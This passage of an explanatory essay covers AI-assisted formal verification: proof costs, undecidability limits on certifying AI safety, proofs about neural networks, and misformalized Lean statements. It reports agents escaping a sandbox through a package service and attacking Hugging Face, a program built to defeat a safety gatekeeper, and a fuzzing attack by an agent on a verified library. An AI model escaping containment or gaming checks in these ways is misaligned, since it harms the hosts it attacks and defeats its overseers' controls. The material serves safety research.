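140,000 × $12.60 ≈ $1.8 million
```

The original proof took 20 person-years, which would cost $4 million at $200,000 per person-year. But the price per goal is very uncertain. At $0.48 each, the price in the cheaper VeriContest run, 70,000 goals would cost about $34,000. Xu and colleagues report that Aleph, Logical Intelligence's agent, cost $68 per problem on a set of Putnam problems. At that price, the same 70,000 goals would cost $4.8 million.

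The estimate also starts from a finished list of 70,000 correct goals, which an agent receives one at a time, so it leaves out the work of finding and revising them. The seL4 team had to discover more than 150 invariants, and how they depended on one another, before most of those goals existed. Donaldson describes how a minor lemma can turn out to need extra machinery, which engineers then have to add to every theorem that depends on it.

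Someone would also have to write the specification, which took about four person-months for seL4, and deal with the goals that the agent could not prove. AxProverBase proves only 54 percent of the Putnam problems. The higher figure includes some maintenance because it counts goals from past versions, but it leaves out future versions and the work of deciding how an invariant should change when the code does.

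The estimate could be too high in other respects. Many of the 70,000 goals are probably routine, and existing automated tools might prove them for almost nothing. Agents are also getting cheaper. Most agents edit a proof as text, then look up each error by its line number, and every lookup sends the whole conversation back to the model. Xu and colleagues built an agent that instead edits a tree in which each step shows what remains to prove. On problems that both agents solved, an agent from Amazon cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much as theirs.

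### How much labour remains

The competitiveness objection to proof-based safety rested on four claims: proofs take too much skilled labour, verified systems fall behind unverified ones, nobody can write a specification for open-ended behaviour, and learned systems have no structure that people can prove things about.

The claim about labour is now much weaker for software with a clear specification. Read cautiously, the evidence suggests a four- or five-fold saving. The other cases suggest larger savings, but their accounting is less careful. Once people have settled the statements to be proved and divided up the work, agents can now do almost all the remaining proof.

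Language models also reduce the skill required. Donaldson, who had shifted most of his work to randomised testing because he struggled to make formal methods scale, used AI to complete a sizeable proof in Lean without having used Lean before. He thinks the best models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement, and has begun a large verification project funded by ARIA. His optimism is significant because he knew the old difficulties well, though he now has a stake in the new approach. He still expects AI to do little to help people acquire deep expertise, because they often learn by being stuck for a while.

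But Kleppmann's prediction has not yet come true. Swarat Chaudhuri of Google DeepMind told Wired that this kind of verification had a long way to go before it could cover all the world's software, as Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* and Infobae report.

### Cheap proofs and cheap code

AI has also made unverified software cheaper. Yao notes that language models can produce large amounts of code from vague descriptions, and Donaldson says they greatly reduce the cost of creating software, or at least early prototypes. If competitors can write unverified code for much less, a verified product may be at just as big a disadvantage as before.

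The seL4 team's estimate for a second microkernel can illustrate this. They expected the proof to take about 6 of the 8 person-years of work, leaving 2 for everything else. The savings below are hypothetical:

| | Ordinary development | Proof | Proof ÷ development |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 person-years | 6 person-years | 3 |
| Proof 5 times cheaper | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Both 5 times cheaper | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3 |
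| Proof 5 times cheaper, development 10 times | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |

This ratio of proof cost to programming cost is close to what Christiano wanted to reduce to zero. It stays the same if both costs fall by the same proportion, and it rises if programming gets cheaper faster than proof does. For a company that competes on price and features and can tolerate bugs, this is a serious argument against verification.

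The competitiveness objection is weaker where software has to be reliable, because the alternative to proof there is human review and testing. AI can write code much faster than people can read it, so human review may become the largest expense. A proof can replace some of that review, so its cost should be compared with the cost of the review it saves.

The argument also doesn't apply to a buyer who weighs the price of a proof against the cost of failure. If a proof removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, a $5 million proof pays for itself when failure would cost at least $5 billion. Cutting the proof's price to $1 million lowers that threshold to $1 billion. This calculation doesn't include the price of writing the program, so cheaper proofs make more software worth verifying even if unverified code becomes nearly free.

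For AI developers, the ratio is different again, because Christiano compared the extra cost of safety with the cost of the whole AI system. If a company spends $1 billion on a system, a $1.8 million verified microkernel to confine it adds less than 0.2 percent. Twenty person-years of manual proof at $200,000 each would have added 0.4 percent. Cost alone therefore cannot explain why developers did not verify the software around their AI. The shortage of experts, the delay, and doubts about how much protection verification would give were probably more important, and AI reduces both the shortage and the delay.

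### Keeping up with unverified software

A verified program can fall behind by running slowly or by being slow to change. Programs that are easy to reason about are often slow, and the list-reversing program from the beginning is a good example. Each time it puts an element last, it has to copy the list built so far. For 1,000 elements, this takes 499,500 copies. A faster version carries the reversed part along as a second input, `acc`, and needs only about 1,000 steps:

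```
go []        acc = acc
go (x :: xs) acc = go xs (x :: acc)
```

We can prove by induction that `go xs acc = reverse xs ++ acc`, and therefore that `go xs []` equals `reverse xs`. Lean can then run the fast version wherever a program calls the slow one, and every theorem about `reverse` still applies. Wang and colleagues' agents used this method to speed up the Lean version of CompCert, which was initially too slow for practical testing. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) treats the general task of finding a faster program and a proof that it is equivalent to the original, and reports that agents can do this.

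Agents also sped up the code that CompCert produces. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to work on the Lean version and 24 hours on the Rocq version, requiring that the correctness theorem still hold. Across 29 small programs, the best Lean version produced code that took 11.7 percent less time to run than the original CompCert's, compared with 2.3 percent less for the best Rocq version. On ten inputs from a standard set of larger programs, the reductions were 6.9 and 2.2 percent. The experiment included only one attempt in each language, so it cannot show that Lean caused the difference.

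Speed was never the main disadvantage of verified software, but the 11.7 percent gain is substantial, given that CompCert's code ran 12 percent slower than GCC's in 2009. It doesn't show that the gap has closed, because the test programs and machines were different and GCC has changed since then.

Slow development was a greater handicap. The seL4 team once needed up to a week to prove a change that had taken a day to program. In 24 hours, Astra produced 106 variants of the Lean compiler that passed a complete check of the program and its proofs, or about one every 14 minutes. Some changes, such as new rules of thumb for assigning registers, need no new proof because a verified checker tests each assignment. Even so, agents can revise a large verified program much faster than people could. Donaldson thinks that if AI can update proofs as code changes, the 1979 argument that constant change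 would make verification fail is much weaker.

These optimisations didn't change what the compiler had to do, so the agents could keep the same theorem. A new feature usually needs a new specification, which someone has to write and review. Each new release may also need new proofs. DeepMind's proof covers one compiled version of libsignal, and even recompiling the same source code with a newer compiler could produce different instructions. Sun and colleagues also consider it an open question whether people can maintain AI-written proofs as a library evolves. Verified software can now change much faster than before, but there is little evidence yet about how well its verification can be maintained over years of ordinary development.

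### What to prove

DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications rather than proofs. They concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," Tom's Hardware reports. Chaudhuri does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to letting it take exams it has set for itself. AI is also worse at writing specifications than programs. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from a problem's description 92 percent of the time, but a correct specification only 48 percent.

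The software in these cases all had something definite to specify. ChaCha20 has a published standard, CompCert has a mathematical definition of C, and Signal has a documented protocol with known security goals. No such document exists for open-ended behaviour, so lowering the cost of proof does not answer the claim about specifications. It may make the problem more prominent, because specification becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

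The claim about learned systems is also unaffected, since an agent that proves theorems about code still needs code that works for reasons it can use in a proof. In a new project called Keystone, Donaldson and his colleagues plan to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once, where a fault could expose one customer's data to another. This would bring verification close to a language model, but it would not answer the claim about learned systems.

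This software has an unusually clear specification for such a large system, because a model computes each piece of text with a precise mathematical function of its numbers and the text so far. Engineers use many tricks to calculate that function quickly, and the project aims to prove that the fast software still gives the right result. Such a proof would show only that the software calculates the function correctly, so a model that training has left inclined to give dangerous advice would still be inclined to give it when run on verified software.

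## What cheaper proof search cannot settle: undecidable questions and learned networks

A better prover finds more of the proofs that exist, but some questions have no general method for solving them. The standard example is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In 2026 several papers used such results to argue that nobody can check AI safety in general, however good machines become at proving theorems.

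### One witness or every input

Kang and Kim compare OpenAI's October catalogue with an incident in July. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, a language model proposed candidates (proofs in October, attacks in July) and a computer checked each one.

To show that a theorem is provable, one proof is enough, and logicians call it a witness. The safety of the July environment was a claim about every possible input. One successful attack refutes such a claim, but any number of failed attacks leaves it open. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. Logicians label the two kinds of claim like this:

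```
Σ₁:  for some w, R(a, w)         e.g. w is a proof of sentence a
Π₁:  for every w, not R(a, w)    e.g. no input w breaks program a
```

R is a check that a computer always finishes. For programs, w also includes a number of steps, since a program might run forever.

One might hope that if a very good model looks for an attack and finds none, people could safely conclude that none exists. Kang and Kim prove that this fails in general, a result they call Proposer Independence. Let π(a, k) be the k-th candidate that the model proposes for problem a, and let b(a) be the number of candidates it may try. The search H then works as follows:

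```
H(a) = yes   if R(a, π(a, k)) holds for some k ≤ b(a)
H(a) = no    otherwise
```

Let Y be the set of problems that have a witness. Every "yes" from H is correct, because the search has found a witness. But if no program can decide which problems belong to Y, then H wrongly answers "no" on infinitely many members of Y. The theorem assumes only that π and b are computable and always give a result.

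To prove this, suppose H were wrong on only finitely many problems. Adding a table of the correct answers to those problems would then produce a search that decides Y, which is impossible. The argument does not depend on how capable π is, so it applies both to a model trained on every proof ever written and to a program that tries all candidates in order.

The set of unsafe programs is undecidable under mild conditions. For any machine, we can write a program that simulates it and then does something forbidden if the simulation halts. This program is unsafe exactly when the machine halts, so a method that could always decide whether a program is unsafe would solve the halting problem. The set of provable sentences is also undecidable.

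A wrong "no" in a search for attacks may lead people to rely on an unsafe program, while a wrong "no" in a search for a safety proof only leads them to reject a program they could have used. A developer who runs a program only after finding a safety proof therefore avoids the dangerous error, and a better prover makes needless rejections rarer. The theorem also gives no error rate, and infinitely many mistakes could still be a tiny fraction of all cases.

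### The rulebook theorem

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
- The rules concern what a program visibly does, rather than how its author wrote it.
- Every verdict needs a finite certificate that a computer can check.

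A rule might forbid a program from ever taking some action, such as opening a safe. A rulebook can cover every program that breaks this rule, because the certificate is the number of steps after which the safe opens. But no rulebook can cover every program that obeys it without also covering one that doesn't. Two harder rules are that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that a program must eventually answer every request. For either of these, no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that comply or exactly those that don't.

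For a given sound rulebook, we can write a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be wrong. So a sound rulebook never certifies the program, and the program never opens the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each needed fewer than 950 extra characters. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reports a similar limit for a gate that approves changes to an AI. If proposed changes can refer to the gate, no gate that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

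Other programs are hard to certify for more ordinary reasons. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is true. Better provers help with programs like this. The Riemann hypothesis can also be stated as a claim that a computer can check for each whole number in turn, so Alpöge's proof of it showed that a program looking for a counterexample will never find one.

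Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state a program can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A time limit also makes the question decidable, but deciding it can still take a long time. A program limited to T steps can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict says. If the program has enough steps left to do this, the verdict is wrong. Pérez-Acle concludes that a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program for all T steps. This assumes that programs can simulate one another efficiently and refer to their own code.

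Programs like these are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30 percent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These results offer little reassurance about programs written by an AI trying to get past the test, since it would not write them at random.

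### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita treats an AGI as a program that can carry out any computation, and safety as a property of the results it gives for each input. Rice's theorem, a 1953 extension of Turing's result, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. An exhaustive check of one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, though it may take too long to carry out, but no algorithm can settle the question for all finite systems at once.

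Gumbau Mezquita then considers an AI that rewrites itself according to some upgrade rule. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The rule is computable and always produces a new program.
- What the new program computes depends only on what the old one computed.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never gives any result counts as unsafe, and upgrading it does not make it safe.

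Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the upgrade will leave its safety unchanged. The last assumption is odd because a program that does nothing is usually harmless, but a similar proof works if such programs count as safe and stay safe. The result is separate from Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs.

A system can keep changing what it computes and still have a lasting certificate of safety, contrary to what Gumbau Mezquita infers. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every input, and suppose each upgrade compares the current version's answers to the inputs 0 and 1. If they match, the new version gives that answer plus one to every input. Otherwise, the new version never answers anything. This rule satisfies all four assumptions. A system that starts by answering 0 to every input will next answer 1 to every input,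 then 2, and so on. It never stops changing, and a simple induction proves that every version is safe.

The paper also argues that one AGI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor capable of the job would be just as hard to verify. That may be true of a supervisor that has to predict everything the first AGI might do. A proof checker has a much easier job, because it examines one proof at a time and doesn't need the ability to rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers can avoid the theorem by allowing only a fixed set of safe changes, though this gives up some capacity for self-improvement.

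### Choosing programs that have proofs

These theorems concern methods that must judge every program, which engineers rarely need. Kang and Kim point out that a particular program can still have a safety proof, usually one based on an invariant. They recommend designing any system that contains an AI agent with proof in mind, as the seL4 team did with their microkernel, instead of building it first and trying to prove it safe later.

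A gatekeeper can likewise admit only programs with proofs. Pérez-Acle describes what such a gatekeeper needs:

```
programs it must admit  ⊆  programs it admits  ⊆  safe programs
```

One existing example is the eBPF verifier, which decides which small programs may run inside an operating system's kernel. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. The same approach suits code written by AI, because an agent whose program is rejected can write another that does the same job and is easier to prove safe. When proofs are easier to find, a verifier can admit more programs without admitting any unsafe ones.

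The reply is weaker when people cannot choose the program. A coding agent may have to run whatever software its user already has, and much of that software has no safety proof. Developers can instead confine the agent in a sandbox and prove the sandbox safe, but this works only if every way out passes through the sandbox's controls. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant only for fetching software packages, which they could also use to send other requests. As Kang and Kim note, a proof that assumed the service only fetched packages would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. This failure comes from a wrong model of the system rather than from undecidability.

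The reply also fails if the safe, provable design does much less than its rivals, which is the competitiveness objection again. And it has little bearing on learned networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from an engineer's design.

### Proofs about small networks

The main obstacle to proving things about a neural network by itself is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability. A network of fixed size that reads a limited amount of text performs a finite calculation, so someone could in principle run it on every input. But GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 text fragments and reads up to 1,024 at a time. That allows about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ inputs of full length, so a useful proof has to cover huge numbers of them at once. Undecidability is more relevant to an agent that calls the network repeatedly and stores its results, because such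 an agent is closer to a general program.

The most common proofs of this kind concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. The simplest method replaces each input number with a range and calculates the range of possible values after every layer. It always gives a valid bound, but often a loose one. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one layer copies it twice, and the next subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the method does not record that the copies are equal, so it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width accumulates over many layers. Better methods track how each value depends on the input, which takes more calculation.

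Another difficulty is that people often verify an exported copy of a network, which may behave slightly differently from the one that runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets people define a network once in Lean, then both run that definition and prove things about it. The fast code for graphics chips is still outside the proof, so users have to test or assume that it agrees with the definition.

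The tested networks are tiny by current standards. One is a single layer that recognises digits in images of 8 by 8 pixels. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified that 318 of its answers would stay the same if every input value changed by up to 0.02. On 30 robustness problems for networks that read larger handwritten digits, a method using simple ranges certified none, and the best method checked in Lean certified six. A specialised program outside Lean reported success on 13. Precision also takes more computing time. One step in designing a neural controller took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of computer arithmetic.

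Robustness is also a weak guarantee, because a robust network can still give wrong answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, which is closer to what users want. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all.

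To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the networks did the task. Each network pays much more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies the number it attends to. Using this explanation greatly reduced the calculation, but it also weakened the guarantee:

| Proof method | Approximate calculations | Average accuracy proved |
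|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation left out small, apparently random parts of the networks' calculations, and a proof has to allow for these doing as much harm as possible. Suppose there are 100 leftover terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1 in size, but in the worst case they add up to 10. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation of unexplained noise a key obstacle to proofs about larger networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses such proofs to judge explanations, on the grounds that more faithful explanations allow tighter bounds and shorter proofs.

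### The missing description of a large network

A large network's code and billions of weights describe exactly what it computes, but a proof needs a shorter description that is still accurate enough to reason from, such as "it attends to the largest number and copies it". Such a description plays much the same part as the invariants in a proof about software. Nobody has one for a whole language model.

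Researchers often try to describe a language model by training a second network to imitate one of its layers using only a few features at a time, each with a label people can understand. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such networks on five families of language models. In one example, the main features for a sentence concerned cultivating a pathogen, which would lead a safety auditor to block the request. After a slight rewording with synonyms, the main features concerned workplace culture, and the auditor would have allowed the request.

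Ladner and Althoff then adapted robustness methods to prove how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates when someone replaces words with synonyms. They proved such limits for GPT-2, but only one layer at a time, because current verifiers cannot handle the whole model. The stand-ins were less accurate in later layers. Retraining one of them with verification in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a rewording.

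Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself. Its prediction of the next word changed in 21 percent of cases when the researchers replaced a single word with a synonym. The model is not robust in those cases, so no proof of robustness exists. A prover that needs less compute would help more where a network has a simple structure that people have not yet noticed. AI can already find invariants for short programs, and it might learn to describe networks in a similar way. But the search can succeed only if a short, accurate description exists, and training does not guarantee one. Developers may have to train networks to be easier to describe, as Ladner and Althoff did with their stand-in, and nobody yet knows how much ability a large model would lose if trained this way.

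## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

A valid proof can still mislead people if the formal statement differs from what its author meant. Researchers call such a statement a misformalization. The Collatz conjecture is easy to get wrong in this way. Start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. Here is a natural attempt to state it in Lean:

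```
def step (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

theorem collatz (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, step^[k] n = 1
```

The last line means that for every n, some number of steps k leads from n to 1. But ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0. Half of 0 is 0, so a sequence that starts there never reaches 1, and the statement is false. Lean will correctly accept a disproof only a few lines long, but that disproof does not refute the conjecture. Adding the assumption `0 < n` repairs the statement.

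In July 2025, someone claimed online to have proved the conjecture in Lean from a statement with this mistake. When Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked other Lean users about the claim, one of them noticed within minutes that it did not exclude zero. The file also contained 32 errors, so Lean had never accepted it. (A "disproof" of the conjecture from July 2026 had a different cause, a bug in Lean's kernel, according to skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.)

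### Definitions in other files

The Collatz mistake is visible in the theorem statement itself. But most theorems use definitions from other files, which rely on further definitions, and an unexpected detail in any of them can change what the theorem means.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of textbook exercises. The exercise is to show that if a non-empty set of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. An AI translated this into Lean almost word for word. The textbook takes for granted that every matrix in the set has an inverse. In Mathlib, however, `A⁻¹` is defined for every matrix, and it is the zero matrix when A has no inverse. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity, so the Lean statement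 is false. A reader can discover this only by knowing or looking up Mathlib's definition. Three human reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

Mathlib has many such conventions, because a function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists several, including 2/0 = 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. A statement that uses these conventions carelessly can mean something its author never intended, although the conventions do not make Lean's logic inconsistent.

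A mistake can also make a theorem far too easy. One problem in the CombiBench benchmark was meant to assume that N is the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean version assumed that no number below N, including 0, is a period. Every sequence repeats after 0 steps, so the assumptions contradicted each other, and a prover could derive any conclusion from them.

### How often translations go wrong

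AlphaProof could learn from wrong translations, but anyone relying on a theorem needs a correct translation. Lean's compiler is little help because it rejects only badly formed statements. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (in the real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. One version is right, one is false because it allows the empty set, and one is trivially true. In a pilot study, 19 percent of an autoformalizer's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

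Zhang and colleagues tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their agent, which could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages, produced translations that compiled for 198 statements (87.2 percent), but only 131 (57.7 percent of all 227) also met the faithfulness threshold. Three people then reviewed the 67 rejected translations without seeing the models' grades, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong.

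Much of the problem came from how agents responded to error messages, because an agent that keeps editing until the errors stop may end up with a different theorem. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9. When it could run Lean and revise its work, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. Accepted translations still rose from 45 to 127. Among the agents that could run Lean, the judges accepted 83 percent of translations finished in one or two steps, but only 12 percent of those that took 19 to 24.

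Experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 recent papers from that journal. After they had reviewed every statement in depth, AI models found mistakes in 11 of the 50.

In seven other cases, the Lean statement matched the paper, but the paper had left out an assumption without which its theorem was false. For example, one theorem gives an upper limit that is a multiple of log ℓ. If ℓ is 1, that limit is 0, but the quantity it bounds is positive. Specialists would understand that ℓ has to be at least 2, but a Lean statement has to include that assumption explicitly.

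| Statements | How people judged them | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| 50 journal theorems, written by experts | AI audit after expert review, with experts checking the findings | 11 (22%) |
| 100 from *Formal Conjectures*, a Google DeepMind collection | earlier corrections, human checks and AI checks | at least 14 (14%) |
| 198 compiled translations by Zhang and colleagues' agent | two AI judges, then human review of everything they rejected | at least 54 (27%) |

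*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the DeepMind collection, reports that of its 14 unfaithful statements, seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker ones are the most dangerous, because a prover can prove them and appear to have solved the intended problem.

### A second model as judge

Newer models seem to translate much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, and more than 94 percent of each model's translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of them in total. Two newer models reviewed these rejections and attributed only four to faulty translations, most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2, and some to exercises that were false or ambiguous.

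This is what we should expect when a fallible judge grades a good translator. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones:

| Out of 1,000 translations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 are wrong | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10 are wrong | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A judge that was useful for checking a poor translator therefore raises mostly false alarms when it checks a good one, and people may stop investigating the alarms. The judge also misses some errors.

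Adding another judge may not help much. Gemini accepted 98.7 percent of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes. The low error rates for the newest models are also uncertain. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it helped review its own translations. This kind of review missed about one error in six on translations that people had already labelled, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have been trained on them.

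Some of the evidence against GPT-5.2 does not depend on any judge. In nine cases, the model gave different grades to two translations of the same exercise, and Lean proved the translations equivalent.

### What the proofs of lean-zip covered

The same questions arise in proofs about software. lean-zip, the Lean version of the zlib compression library, is a good example because someone tested it thoroughly soon after its proofs appeared. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026), the Lean developer Kim Morrison built it with Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026.

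kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the weekend attack on the library in April. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the attacking Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two defects that the proofs did not cover.

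The first was in the archive parser, which reads ZIP files. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains. The agent made a 156-byte file in which this figure was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The parser used the figure without checking it, tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. An attacker could use such a file to shut down any service that opens ZIP files with lean-zip. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded figure with the file's actual size. Nobody had proved anything about the parser, so the bug did not contradict any theorem.

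The other defect was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴, as a car's odometer does after its last digit. If n is the largest possible number, this happens:

```
24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,   which wraps around to 23
```

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The excess overwrites whatever is next in memory, and attackers can sometimes exploit this to take control of a program. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this fault.

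| Part | What supported it | What testing found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | a proof that decompressing recovers the original | no memory faults |
| Archive parser | no proof | a crash from a false size |
| Lean's runtime | an assumption that it works | a memory overflow |

The post's title is a little unfair, since the proofs were sound and covered what they were said to cover, but a crash matters just as much to a server's operator whichever file contains the fault. The two defects also needed different remedies. Proving more about lean-zip could have prevented the crash, but the runtime, which all of its proofs relied on, needed a separate fix. A 156-byte ZIP file could also trigger the runtime fault, because the parser passed on the false size. Proving that the parser rejects any size larger than the file would have blocked this route, but other Lean programs would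 have remained vulnerable.

### Miranda's argument

In *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), Stanford researcher Brando Miranda argues that proof makes the human part of checking small enough to manage. His colleagues worry that AI produces text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim and become confident without understanding. Miranda replies that people do not need to read everything. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very long, but the statement is short. If a machine checks the proof, a person only has to decide whether the question is the right one, which here means checking that the Lean statement correctly expresses the theorem. This is far less work than reading the proof.

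Miranda admits this task is not trivial, and he considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. People still have to understand the statement, definitions and assumptions, so careless reading remains dangerous.

Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the best case for his argument, because its statement takes one line and uses only familiar ideas. Checking that the proved statement is the intended one takes more work as specifications get longer. The 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description behind the Signal proof would fill about 500 pages, and a mistake on any page could matter.

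New concepts also add to the work. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers by how hard it would be just to state their main results in Lean. They managed 36 of the 40 easiest but attempted none of the 74 in the two hardest groups, which need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Newly written definitions would lack the years of use that help expose mistakes. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for research in economics and computation, says the key bottleneck is checking that statements match their papers, and reports that errors in this step were the most common kind its team found.

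Miranda goes further and suggests that most of what people care about, even love, has a structure that mathematics could in principle express. This may be true, but it does not help someone who has to write the specification. A formal definition of a good relationship would be long, new and disputed, so a statement that relied on it would not be easy to check by reading. His argument is strong for mathematics and for programs with a clearly defined task, but much weaker for open-ended behaviour.

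### Testing a statement

People can test a statement by proving simple facts about it, often called sanity theorems. For the Collatz definition, proving that 6 reaches 1 in eight steps would show that `step` works, but it would not reveal the missing condition. Trying 0, the smallest input the statement allows, would reveal it. Trying to prove that `A * A⁻¹` is always the identity would expose Mathlib's convention about inverses. Proving that one example satisfies all the assumptions rules out a contradiction among them. About 36 percent of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts of this kind.

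Automated proof search helps here too. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the DeepMind collection, and people who inspect its results mostly find misformalizations. A surprisingly easy proof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to recheck the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote simpler checkers that look for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and warn when they cannot prove that a divisor is non-zero. Across about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks, these checkers produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 defects that Lean could confirm. Many of the problems are duplicates, so these counts do not give an error rate.

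People can test a software specification by checking that it rejects programs they know to be wrong. For example, the requirement `reverse [x] = [x]` rules out the program that always returned an empty list. DeepMind ran this kind of check for Signal by putting old bugs back into the code. Donaldson also recommends fuzzing specifications, since a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in them.

Definitions need as much scrutiny as axioms because they can change a theorem's meaning just as much, but Lean's `#print axioms` command does not list them. *Lean Atlas* describes a tool that picks out the definitions and statements a person needs to review. CC cites its finding that 95 to 99 percent of a project's proofs need no human review. That would make reviewing 20 to 100 times more efficient if every item took equally long, but *Lean Atlas* counts items rather than hours, and the remaining few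 percent may be the slowest to read. Using Mathlib's definitions reduces the work because many people have examined them, although the matrix example shows that even a well-examined definition can be wrong for the purpose.

Reviewing the statement before anyone starts on the proof also helps. In *LeanMarathon*, a separate agent first compares each target theorem with its source, and it cannot edit what it reviews. *EconCSLib* shows a human reviewer the original statement, the Lean version, and a translation of the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics by an AI that has not seen the paper. The reviewer can then check the Lean version wherever the translation differs from the original.

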